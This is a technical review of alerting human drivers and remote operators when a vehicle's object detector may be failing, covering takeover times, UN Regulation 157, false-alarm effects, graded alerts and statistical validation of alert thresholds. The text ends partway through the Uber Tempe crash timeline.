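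The buffer is the time the driver needs to deal with the situation after first touching the controls. Across the listed experiments, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer implied by the recommendation averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time budget comes after the driver has reacted. In one experiment that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit.

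A car would predict takeover time from its own sensors, which measure traffic and speed, and a cabin camera, which shows what the driver is doing. Sensors on the steering wheel and pedals are well tested for this purpose. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising but sensitive to lighting. Measures of mental state, such as heart rate, are noisier still.

A time budget can also be too long. Drivers given more time use more of it, and past some point their driving doesn't improve. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, with the best outcomes in the middle, but only qualitatively, so they can't locate the peak. They also cite a warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm because nothing on the road seems wrong.

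### Control after the takeover

Researchers usually measure takeover time until the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Neither movement shows that the driver understands the scene. Putting hands on the wheel is largely a reflex, and the time it takes hardly varies between scenarios. When time is short, drivers respond quickly but tend to overreact.

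A task can leave a driver's reaction time almost unchanged and still make the driving worse. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* found that four factors significantly influence takeover time: the time budget, repeated exposure, silent failures and handheld tasks. Control after the takeover also depends on the type of request, the driving environment, hands-free tasks, the level of automation, trust, fatigue and alcohol. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that reaction time alone is not enough to judge takeover quality, and studies how long drivers need to stabilise the car.

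Engineers who estimate r from reaction times alone will therefore set it too high.

### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a car that does all the driving within a motorway lane must hand control back to the driver. The request to the driver is called a "transition demand". The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The details below come from the version that took effect in January 2023.

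If the reason for the handover is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop by itself before that point if the driver does nothing. For anything unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds.

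If the driver still hasn't responded, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once. At 25 m/s, driving for 10 seconds and then braking at 4 m/s², normally the limit for this manoeuvre, covers 328 metres. If the car didn't slow down first, a demand for a motorway exit would have to come at least that far before the exit.

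The camera in the earlier example had a range of only 100 metres, but under these rules the driver's reaction time would not determine whether the car hits an obstacle. The car has to make an emergency manoeuvre once braking below 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. At 25 m/s, that point is 62.5 metres from a stationary obstacle. Under the regulation, the alert is therefore a way to hand over the driving, and the car has to avoid sudden obstacles itself.

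The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. If it has not detected at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, it treats the driver as unavailable and warns them. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. Films and games on the car's built-in screens must stop when a demand begins.

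A broader regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), governments have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The same UN body has prepared a parallel global technical regulation for countries that write such rules into their own law.

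### When there is no alert at all

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to recognise every situation in which it should hand control back to the driver. The car cannot do this when its detector misses an object with low uncertainty, an error researchers call a silent failure.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers cope better with silent failures if they can see what the car perceives. They put 48 people in a motion simulator of a Level 2 car, which the driver has to supervise. Each person faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers projected boxes around the objects the car had detected onto the road view for one group, the car's planned path for a second, and both for a third. A fourth group had no display. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned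 path ran straight through it.

Drivers intervened in 186 of the 218 events analysed, or 85 percent. The displays had no statistically significant direct effect on this success rate (p = 0.2), but the researchers found an indirect link. Displays were associated with higher self-reported awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. The display with boxes alone raised awareness most. The one that combined boxes and path raised it less, perhaps because it was cluttered, but produced the most trust, a risky combination when the car is about to fail.

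The indirect link is weak evidence. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time, so success may have raised their ratings, rather than awareness helping them succeed. But with only 12 people per display, the study had a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it doesn't show that displays are useless.

Lighting and visibility mattered far more than the displays. The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and drivers intervened about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first. The paper is inconsistent about why night was worse. Its results show lower awareness at night, but its discussion describes higher awareness and a "night-time vigilance effect".

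The success rate is probably higher than it would be on a road. Participants had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six in one drive. The simulator also counted any firm steering or braking before the collision as a success and skipped the rest of the event, so some of those drivers might have crashed if it had continued.

### Complying with alerts and relying on silence

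*Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways an alert system affects people. Compliance means responding when an alert sounds, and reliance means carrying on with something else when it doesn't.

False alarms appear to reduce both compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting that no alert means no problem). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether false alarms and misses affect the two separately in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students steered a target on a screen while an imperfect aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. This complicates the simplest account, in which false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, so moving the threshold exchanges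 one for the other.

A Level 2 supervisor should rely as little as possible on the absence of an alert, but a Level 3 driver or a remote assistant has to rely on it. If false alarms make them check even when there is no alert, they lose the benefit of the automation.

### Does crying wolf make people ignore real alerts?

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real. About nine in ten participants responded roughly in proportion to the share that were real. The rest mostly answered all of them or none. When missing a real alarm is much worse than responding to a false one, answering every alarm is a better strategy than responding in proportion.

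If drivers behaved like this, it would be a serious problem for a monitor of rare failures, since fewer than 1 percent of its alerts may be real, as the base-rate example showed. The results can't be extrapolated directly from 25 percent to 1 percent, though, and no lives depended on the laboratory alarms.

In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied real work and came to a different result. They analysed 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were getting too close, of which about 45 percent were false. Controllers left more alerts without a response at centres with more false alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

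This is likely because controllers were watching the same aircraft on their own screens and could judge each alert at a glance. An attentive supervisor in a car is in a similar position, but someone reading a book has to stop, look up and search the road before finding out that nothing is wrong.

Even a moderate drop in compliance can change which threshold is best. In the earlier table of four monitor settings, B (3.6 false alarms an hour) had the lowest total loss if the person always prevented the harm (r = 1). Suppose instead that r is 0.5 at B, 0.8 at C (0.36 an hour) and 0.9 at D (0.036 an hour), because people respond better when false alarms are rare. The total loss per 10,000 windows, in units of one false alarm, becomes 625 at B, 370 at C and 461 at D, so B is now the worst of the three. These values of r are invented, and engineers would have to measure the real ones with the people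 who will receive the alerts.

### The 70 percent rule

Designers often cite a rule that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable is worse than no aid. It comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its benefit over working unaided. On that line, the benefit was zero at a reliability of 0.70. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they depended more on the aid.

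The 70 percent figure is an average over laboratory tasks and a poor guide for perception alerts. Reliability in such studies usually means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, which depends on how common failures are. The monitor in the base-rate example judges about 99 percent of time windows correctly, although fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are real. A monitor that never alerted would judge 99.99 percent correctly, so it would also pass the 70 percent test despite being useless.

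Some people also apply the 70 percent rule to the share of alerts that are real. The air traffic system would have failed that test, since about 55 percent of its alerts were real, but the controllers coped well with it. Requiring 70 percent of alerts to be real would mean missing many rare and severe failures.

People in the pooled studies could do the task without help. A remote assistant responsible for 43 cars cannot watch them all, so that job has no unaided performance to compare against.

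The general finding still holds that a bad aid can do harm, because people rely on it when they are busy. Finding out whether a given aid does harm requires testing the person and the aid together, under a realistic workload and with a realistic failure rate.

### Complacency when alerts are rare

Cutting false alarms creates another problem, because people have little reason to stay alert when a system almost never alerts them. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engine gauges. People missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They caught the failures well when monitoring the gauges was their only task, so divided attention was part of the cause.

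Drivers can crash even when they are looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable assistance system on a test track for about half an hour before encountering a stationary car or a bag that the system ignored. Twenty-one of them (28 percent) saw the object but still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

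Rare alerts also give drivers little practice, even though a single earlier takeover made people a second faster in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. Many experiments include several takeovers or a practice run, but a driver who gets an alert once every few months will be almost a first-timer each time. Planned handovers, such as those at motorway exits, could provide some of the missing practice without adding false alarms.

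### Showing people where the detector is uncertain

A system can give a graded alert by showing how uncertain it is about each object and letting the person decide where to look. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this in a randomised experiment with people who check training labels. The 120 participants corrected boxes that a detector had drawn on street images. Half saw ordinary boxes, and half saw boxes whose borders ranged from blue to red according to the detector's predicted variance for the edges.

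The average IoU with carefully corrected labels was 88.28 percent without the colours and 88.98 percent with them. The detector's own boxes scored 86.9 percent, so people improved them by about 1.4 points without the colours and 2.1 points with them. The group with colours was also 7.2 percent faster, taking 24.8 seconds an image instead of 26.7.

Without colours to guide them, people were more likely to adjust boxes with low position uncertainty than boxes with high position uncertainty, so they spent effort on the wrong ones. With the colours, they were more likely to adjust the uncertain boxes. On easy images, the colours made no significant difference to quality or speed.

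The effect is modest and only partly robust. When the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the quality gain shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant overall, although it remained significant on the medium and difficult images. The speed gain across all images also lost significance in a stricter test.

An annotator has 25 seconds for a still image and no other task, so the result applies better to a remote assistant looking at a stopped car than to a driver. People who learn to look where the display is red may also look less carefully at the parts of the image without boxes, where a missed object would be. The experiment didn't test for that.

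### Graded alerts

Graded alerts have two or more levels that show how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed them in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* and found that people could use the extra information to divide their attention better between tasks.

Settings B and D from the earlier table show what grading could offer. The system gives an urgent alert for anything above D's strict threshold and a mild one for anything between the thresholds of D and B. In a million ten-second windows with 100 critical failures, the figures are:

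| Level | Alerts | Real | Share real | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 160 | 60 | 38% | one every 17 hours |
| Mild | 9,934 | 35 | 0.35% | 3.6 an hour |

The two levels together catch the same 95 failures as setting B and raise the same number of false alarms. But the urgent alerts are now credible, so people have a reason to respond to them immediately.

The mild level is the weak point because a person who learns that 99.65 percent of its alerts are false alarms may stop looking at them. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, mild alerts are worth having only if the person prevents the harm in at least 28 percent of the failures they reveal.

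For mild alerts, the car might slow down a little and show a small light instead of making a sound. False alarms would then disrupt the driver less, and the driver would have more time if the problem turned out to be real. Urgent alerts can then use sound or vibration, which people respond to faster.

Graded alerts also depend on accurate scores. If the probabilities are too low for pedestrians at night, real emergencies trigger only the mild alert, which people are most likely to disregard. Low scores also affect an alert with a single threshold, but that alert doesn't indicate to the driver that the danger is small.

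There is little direct evidence from driving. *When there is no rush to take over* examines takeover requests that come in several stages before a motorway exit. Those stages count down to an event known in advance, whereas a perception alert would have to convey doubt about whether anything is wrong. A driver with 1.7 seconds also has no time to go through stages.

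## How can a threshold be validated, and does it hold in new conditions?

A threshold that does well on the recordings used to choose it may do worse on the next drive, even if the roads and weather stay the same. Suppose engineers compare ten monitors on recordings of 40 failures, and each monitor has a true miss rate of 10 percent, so it misses four of the 40 on average. If the monitors' misses are independent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one monitor misses no more than one failure. The engineers would probably pick that monitor and believe that its miss rate is 2.5 percent or lower.

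Comparing many thresholds for one monitor has the same effect, usually to a smaller degree. Shibukawa and colleagues faced this risk because they chose their two thresholds and measured the errors on telescope images from the same night.

### The order of the steps

A sound validation goes through these steps in order:

1. Decide which error to limit, such as the share of failures that draw no alert, and set the limit, α.
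2. Set the error probability, δ, which is the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that really exceeds the limit.
3. List the candidate thresholds and the conditions to test, such as clear weather and rain.
4. Divide the recordings into a training part, a selection part and a test part, keeping each drive whole.
5. Choose the threshold on the selection part.
6. Measure its errors on the test part once, and report the result whatever it is.

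A team has to set its limit on the miss rate before it sees the results. If it finds a miss rate of 6 percent and then raises the limit from 5 to 7 percent, it has not validated its threshold. Patel and Jung, whose experiment with moved thresholds appears below, saved their main limits, error probability and conditions in a dated record before they computed any outcome. They also recorded their predictions and which results would count against them.

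The test part gives a fair result only once. If the threshold fails and the engineers adjust it and retest on the same recordings, they are using those recordings to choose the threshold, and the result becomes too optimistic.

### Limiting the average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose a setting so that the expected loss on the next case stays within a limit. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases. Engineers choose the smallest λ that satisfies:

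n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled cases, R(λ) is their average loss at that setting, and B is the largest possible loss.

For missed alerts, each recorded failure has a loss of 1 if the system raised no alert and 0 if it did. B is then 1, and the condition becomes (missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. A lower alert threshold is more cautious, so engineers choose the highest one that meets the condition.

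In an earlier example, engineers had recordings of 40 failures and wanted to catch 95 percent. The threshold has to flag 39 of them, because one miss gives (1 + 1)/41, or 4.9 percent, which is within the 5 percent limit. Flagging 38 gives (2 + 1)/41, or 7.3 percent, even though 38 is 95 percent of the recordings. With fewer than 19 recorded failures, even a threshold that flags all of them does not meet the limit.

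The added 1 stands for the next failure, which the formula counts as missed because that is the worst case. If the 40 old failures and the new one come from the same source in random order, each of the 41 is equally likely to be the new one.

The guarantee is an average over the next failure and over the recordings that the team happened to have. If many teams each recorded 40 failures and applied the formula, their average miss rate would be 4.9 percent. However, about 40 percent of all teams would have a threshold with a true miss rate above 5 percent, and 8 percent of all teams would have one with a true miss rate above 10 percent.

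The same spread appeared in a test by Angelopoulos and colleagues on images of gut polyps. They used 1,000 images to set a threshold meant to ensure that a network missed no more than 10 percent of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the network missed 9.87 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the missed share often exceeded 10 percent in single divisions.

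The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss of any case. Missed alerts meet this requirement, because lowering the threshold can only add alerts. The share of wrong boxes among accepted boxes can violate it. If a detector accepts four boxes and one is wrong, the share is 25 percent, but a stricter threshold that removes two of the correct boxes raises it to 50 percent.

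Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit is set. Their fix replaces each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can force a very cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with one that adjusts the average loss instead of each individual loss. The second fix gives a lower loss curve, but its proven guarantee holds only as the number of cases approaches infinity.

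*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. First, if the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, the procedure is stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case changes the result little. Second, stability is enough for the guarantee, so procedures that are stable for other reasons can also have one.

### Three settings for one detector

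In the system of Andéol and colleagues, the confidence cut-off, box margin and label rule depend on each other because the margin and labels apply only to boxes that pass the cut-off. The researchers therefore extend conformal risk control to choose all three.

The method calculates two versions of the cut-off from the same images. The more cautious version, which keeps at least as many boxes as the other, is used on new images. The other is used only to choose the margin and the label rule, which therefore have to work even with fewer boxes. A limit of 5 percent for position and 5 percent for labels gives a joint limit of 10 percent.

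Andéol and colleagues used 2,500 COCO images to choose the settings and 2,500 to test them. The measured losses stayed at or very near their limits, but how much the predictions had to be enlarged to achieve this varied greatly with the rule for matching predicted boxes to true objects. The table gives the best results for DETR at a joint limit of 10 percent. Stretch is the square root of the widened box's area divided by the original area.

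| Matching rule | Boxes kept per image | Stretch | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By label | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the two | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

A box with 44 possible labels satisfies the guarantee but is useless. Even the mixture makes each side of a box about 40 percent longer and gives each box nearly nine labels on average. At a joint limit of 20 percent, the mixture lengthened each side by only about 4 percent, but it averaged 0.9 labels per box, so some boxes had no label.

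The guarantee covers true objects but does not limit false boxes. Andéol and colleagues could not extend it to precision because the adjustment for losses that rise with more cautious settings made the loss too large even at its minimum. They also note that they tested on COCO's validation images, which may not be independent of the detectors' development.

The label sets could also help decide when to alert an operator, who might be needed for a set of "paper bag or child" but not for "van or lorry".

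### Limiting the chance of a bad threshold

A guarantee that holds on average over many possible calibration sets gives a manufacturer little assurance about the one threshold it releases. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method with a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

For each candidate threshold, the method first assumes that the threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit α. It then calculates a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing results at least this good if that assumption were true. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold meets the limit.

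The table shows both methods applied to an invented monitor and 200 independent recorded failures, with a limit of 5 percent on missed alerts and δ = 0.05.

| Alert threshold | Failures missed | (missed + 1)/201 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.00004 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.026 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 4.0% | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 6.5% | 0.80 |

Conformal risk control gives a threshold of 0.6, the highest with a value below 5 percent in the third column. Learn then Test rejects 0.6 and gives 0.5. At 0.6 the monitor missed 3.5 percent of the recorded failures, but a monitor with a true miss rate of 5 percent would do at least that well 21 percent of the time.

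Testing five candidate thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing δ by the number of candidates. A candidate's p-value must then be at most 0.01, and the method chooses a threshold of 0.4.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. Engineers set the order of the candidate thresholds in advance, here from lowest to highest, and stop at the first one that fails. They can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The choice of 0.5 in the example relies on this procedure.

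Learn then Test also works for error rates that can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, such as the share of boxes that are wrong, and it can limit several error rates at once. In one example, a classifier answered only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, and the method limited its error rate on answered images to 15 percent, with δ = 0.1. This is close to the alert problem, since the unanswered images correspond to those that would trigger an alert.

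Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied the method to a detector that outlines objects in COCO photographs. They set limits for missed objects, the fit of the outlines and the label sets at the same time. The limit for missed objects allowed the detector to miss half of them, so the experiment shows that the method works on detectors, but not that a detector can meet a limit strict enough for a car.

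Both methods work with any detector, but a poor one gets a more cautious threshold or none at all. Both assume that future cases resemble the selection data. Learn then Test requires independent cases from one source, while conformal risk control requires only that the order of the cases carries no information.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to adjust conformal risk control when the mix of conditions changes by a known amount. If rain makes up 10 percent of the recordings but 30 percent of driving in use, each rainy case gets a weight of 3 and each dry case a weight of 0.78. Weighting cannot correct for a condition absent from the recordings. For arbitrary changes, they prove only that the limit on risk loosens as the new data differ more from the old, and nobody can calculate that difference for a condition without data.

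### How many recordings are enough?

The smallest useful sample contains no errors at all. If the true error rate were α, the chance of n independent cases without an error would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To bring this chance down to δ, engineers need:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1 percent and δ = 0.05, the minimum n is 299. Patel and Jung test a threshold at half of δ, 0.025, because they check for results on both sides of the limit. This raises the minimum to 368.

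| Limit | Cases needed, δ = 0.05 | Cases needed, δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

At δ = 0.05, the minimum sample size with no errors is roughly 3 divided by the error-rate limit. For a 1 percent limit, the minimum is 299 samples, and a single error raises it to 473.

Even if the monitor caught every failure, the team with 40 recorded failures could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses at most 7.2 percent of them. To show that it misses at most 5 percent, the team would need at least 59 failures, or about 1,640 hours of driving at one failure every 28 hours.

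The formula applies to independent cases, and neighbouring frames are not independent. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and come in scenes of about 20 seconds, so each scene has about 40 frames of nearly the same view. If all the frames in a scene are right or wrong together, eight scenes provide only eight independent cases, although they contain about 320 frames. With no errors, eight independent cases can show no limit below 31 percent, while 320 could show a limit of 1 percent.

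The truth usually lies between these extremes. Unless engineers can show that frames are independent, it is safer to count each continuous recording, or sequence, as one case. Even this may overstate the number of independent cases, because several nuScenes scenes can come from the same drive, with the same car and weather.

### Moving a threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung used Learn then Test to check whether a threshold chosen under one condition still keeps the error within its limit under another. The error is the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame, averaged over frames. Their lidar detectors are ensembles of four networks, and the threshold applies to the spatial and existence indicators described earlier. A detection whose indicator exceeds the threshold does not reach the software that plans the car's path.

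The study applied thresholds set in one condition to another, in both directions, between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between KITTI and nuScenes, which each had their own detector. It then calculated a range of plausible error shares in the new condition. A threshold met the limit if the whole range lay below it and exceeded the limit if the whole range lay above it. Otherwise the outcome was undecided. The target limits were 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent, with 5 and 10 percent added for exploration.

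They first treated every frame as independent and repeated the analysis with five random splits of the frames. No condition had enough frames to select a threshold at limits of 0.1 or 0.01 percent. Of the 240 outcomes at the other limits, 168 were conclusive.

The table shows four moves into conditions with more wrong detections. The second column shows in how many of five divisions the threshold exceeded the 1 percent limit.

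| Move and indicator | Exceeded 1% limit | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, near to far, spatial | 1 of 5 | 0.915 → 0.845 | 0.34 → 0.76 |
| nuScenes, near to far, spatial | 0 of 5 | 0.729 → 0.655 | 0.19 → 0.51 |
| nuScenes, clear to rain, existence | 0 of 5 | 0.844 → 0.856 | 0.33 → 0.42 |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 5 of 5 | 0.749 → 0.905 | 0.35 → 0.55 |

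At the 10 percent limit, thresholds set on near objects and applied to far ones, or set in clear weather and applied in rain, exceeded the limit in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Thresholds applied in the reverse direction met the limit in all five.

The rain result shows that wrong detections can exceed the chosen limit even when AUROC does not fall. With the threshold chosen for the 10 percent limit, the share of wrong detections among accepted ones, averaged over frames, rose from 9 percent in clear weather to 17 percent in rain. The threshold rejected nearly the same shares of right and wrong detections as before, but the share of detections that were wrong before thresholding rose from 33 to 42 percent (last column). That increase is enough to explain why the wrong share rose from 12 to 17 percent when all accepted detections are counted together. The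 average over frames rose more because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

The spatial indicator separated right from wrong detections much better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its values were lower on KITTI. The median for correct detections was 0.12, against 0.23 on nuScenes. A threshold chosen on nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25 percent of the wrong detections, compared with 8 percent on nuScenes. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it does not measure such a shift.

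When a threshold chosen in one condition met the 1 percent limit in another, it kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen and used in the same condition did little better, keeping a median of at most 33 percent. With the spatial indicator, the threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes accepted almost no detections. A frame without accepted detections counts as free of errors, so a threshold that rejects nearly everything meets any limit.

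The figures also leave out cars that the ensemble had already missed. A detection counted only if at least three of the four networks agreed on it, and on nuScenes these detections matched only 40 percent of the labelled cars. Keeping 29 percent of those matches would leave about 12 percent of the labelled cars.

When each sequence counted as one case, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided. All five were on nuScenes at the 10 percent limit, and all met it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, fewer than the 299 needed just to select a threshold at 1 percent. Each rain sample had 9 to 12 scenes, and ten scenes without an error cannot show that the error rate is below 26 percent.

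So the experiment does not prove, at its stated error probability, that any threshold exceeded its limit, but the frame counts are still informative. When Patel and Jung kept whole sequences together but counted frames, the thresholds that had exceeded a limit in at least four of five divisions did so again. As a check, they tested thresholds in the same condition where they had chosen them. These exceeded the limit in 5 of 113 cases (4.4 percent), within the 7.5 percent that the method allows.

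The detectors were also weak, and the scenes differed in more than rain, so the figures give little information about how rain would affect a commercial system.

### From withheld detections to alerts

Patel and Jung's threshold withholds detections without alerting an operator. If the system alerted an operator to every detection the threshold now rejects, a wrong detection that was kept would be a missed alert, and a correct detection that was rejected would be a false alarm. A threshold that keeps 29 percent of the correct detections would raise a false alarm for the other 71 percent.

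These percentages do not carry over to a real alert system, which would combine detections and ignore those far from the car's path, but the risks do. An alert threshold chosen in clear weather may miss more failures in rain while AUROC stays the same. A threshold that triggers constant alerts can also meet any limit on missed alerts, so a validation has to report both false alarms and missed alerts.

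Patel and Jung's limit also does not count objects that the detector never found, and rejecting more detections makes that problem worse. They recommend a second limit on missed objects, tested in the same conditions.

A separate threshold for each condition would let a system keep more correct detections in easy conditions, but the car would have to recognise the condition, and a rain sensor can be wrong. A single threshold that passes in every condition avoids the need to recognise the condition. In Patel and Jung's tests, a common threshold for near and far objects never exceeded its limit, but it kept fewer of the correct detections of near objects.

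### What the standards cover

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when a car works as built but not well enough, such as when its detector cannot recognise an object in fog. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed component. ISO 21448 applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and to remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and create a hazard.

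The standard calls the circumstance that sets off such a hazard a "triggering condition". ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. Patel and Jung treat long distance and rain as possible triggering conditions for a lidar detector.

ISO 21448 separates the acceptable risk from the evidence for it. An acceptance criterion might be one accident per X kilometres, based on traffic statistics, and a validation target might be a test drive of Y hours without hazardous behaviour, where X and Y depend on the vehicle and its market. The sample-size formula links the two. If the acceptable rate is one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, a drive without any such event has to last about 30,000 hours to support that rate with 95 percent confidence.

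According to Patel and Jung, the standard's statistical example assumes a single environment and does not explain what its results imply for another. They try to fill this gap with their test.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for the parts of a car that use AI, mainly machine learning. It has sections on designing thresholds and on comparing virtual with physical tests. Patel and Jung report that it lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. It also requires developers to report when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some inputs. ISO marks both documents as due for revision.

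### What recordings cannot show

Validation on recordings can estimate missed alerts and false alarms, but not r, the probability that the person prevents the harm, because recordings don't show how a person would have responded to an alert. ISO 21448 lists simulation, test tracks, long-term driving and monitoring after release as sources of further evidence.

In silent running, engineers install the monitor in cars on ordinary roads but send its alerts to a log instead of the driver. This quickly gives the false-alarm rate for the real mix of roads, weather and traffic. If false alarms occur independently, three hours without one are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one an hour. Missed alerts are harder to count because something else has to reveal the failure, such as a driver who brakes or a person who reviews the recording later.

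Simulators let engineers create rare failures at will and measure how people respond. In the simulator study of silent failures described earlier, 48 people faced six failures each, but the 288 events are not independent, because a slow driver is likely to be slow every time. If each person counts as one case, as each sequence does for Patel and Jung, at least 29 drivers must be tested, and all must succeed, to show that no more than 10 percent would fail. Each display group in that study had 12 people, so even if all 12 succeeded, the result could not show that fewer than 22 percent would fail.

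Participants also know that a simulator cannot hurt them, and repeated failures keep them alert. Researchers can remove the first problem by staging the trial on a test track with a real car and a soft dummy obstacle. They can remove the second by letting people drive for a long time without incident and surprising each of them only once. Each long drive then yields only one data point, but such trials can reveal problems that don't show up in a simulator, such as the misplaced expectations in the test-track study described earlier.

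Engineers can combine evidence from recordings with evidence from a trial. Suppose recordings show that a monitor catches at least 95 percent of failures, and a trial shows that people prevent the harm in at least 90 percent of the failures it catches. Together, the monitor and the people prevent the harm in at least 85.5 percent of all failures. If each result has an error probability of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is up to 10 percent.

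After release, the operator's responses show which alerts were real. Finding missed alerts still takes a search, because nobody reviews a drive that raised no alert. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged ten-second windows contain a failure, reviewers would have to watch about 30,000 randomly chosen windows, or 83 hours of video, and find no failures.

A new version of the detector can make an old threshold wrong even if the roads have not changed, since separately trained networks may put their uncertainty on different scales. The shift between the nuScenes and KITTI detectors suggests how large the difference can be, although their data also differed. ISO/PAS 8800 lists re-training and re-validation among the activities that follow a system's release.

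Patel and Jung propose studying whether tracking the indicator's values during use, which needs no labels, could show that a threshold no longer fits. This tracking would probably have detected the shift between the datasets, but it might detect little change in rain, where the typical values for right and wrong detections each moved by at most 0.03.

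## What has happened in systems that call on a person?

Companies rarely publish the alert thresholds in their products, so most public evidence about alerts on real roads comes from accident investigators, regulators and, in one case, a US senator. In German breast cancer screening, by contrast, researchers measured how often a system in everyday use issued an alert calling for a second look, and how many cancer diagnoses followed.

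### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself at 45 mph (20 m/s). An operator sat behind the wheel to step in if the system failed.

The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

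| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and labels her "vehicle" |
| 5.2 | The label changes to "other" |
| 4.2 | The label changes back to "vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
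| 1.2 | The label changes to "bicycle", and the system recognises that a collision is imminent |
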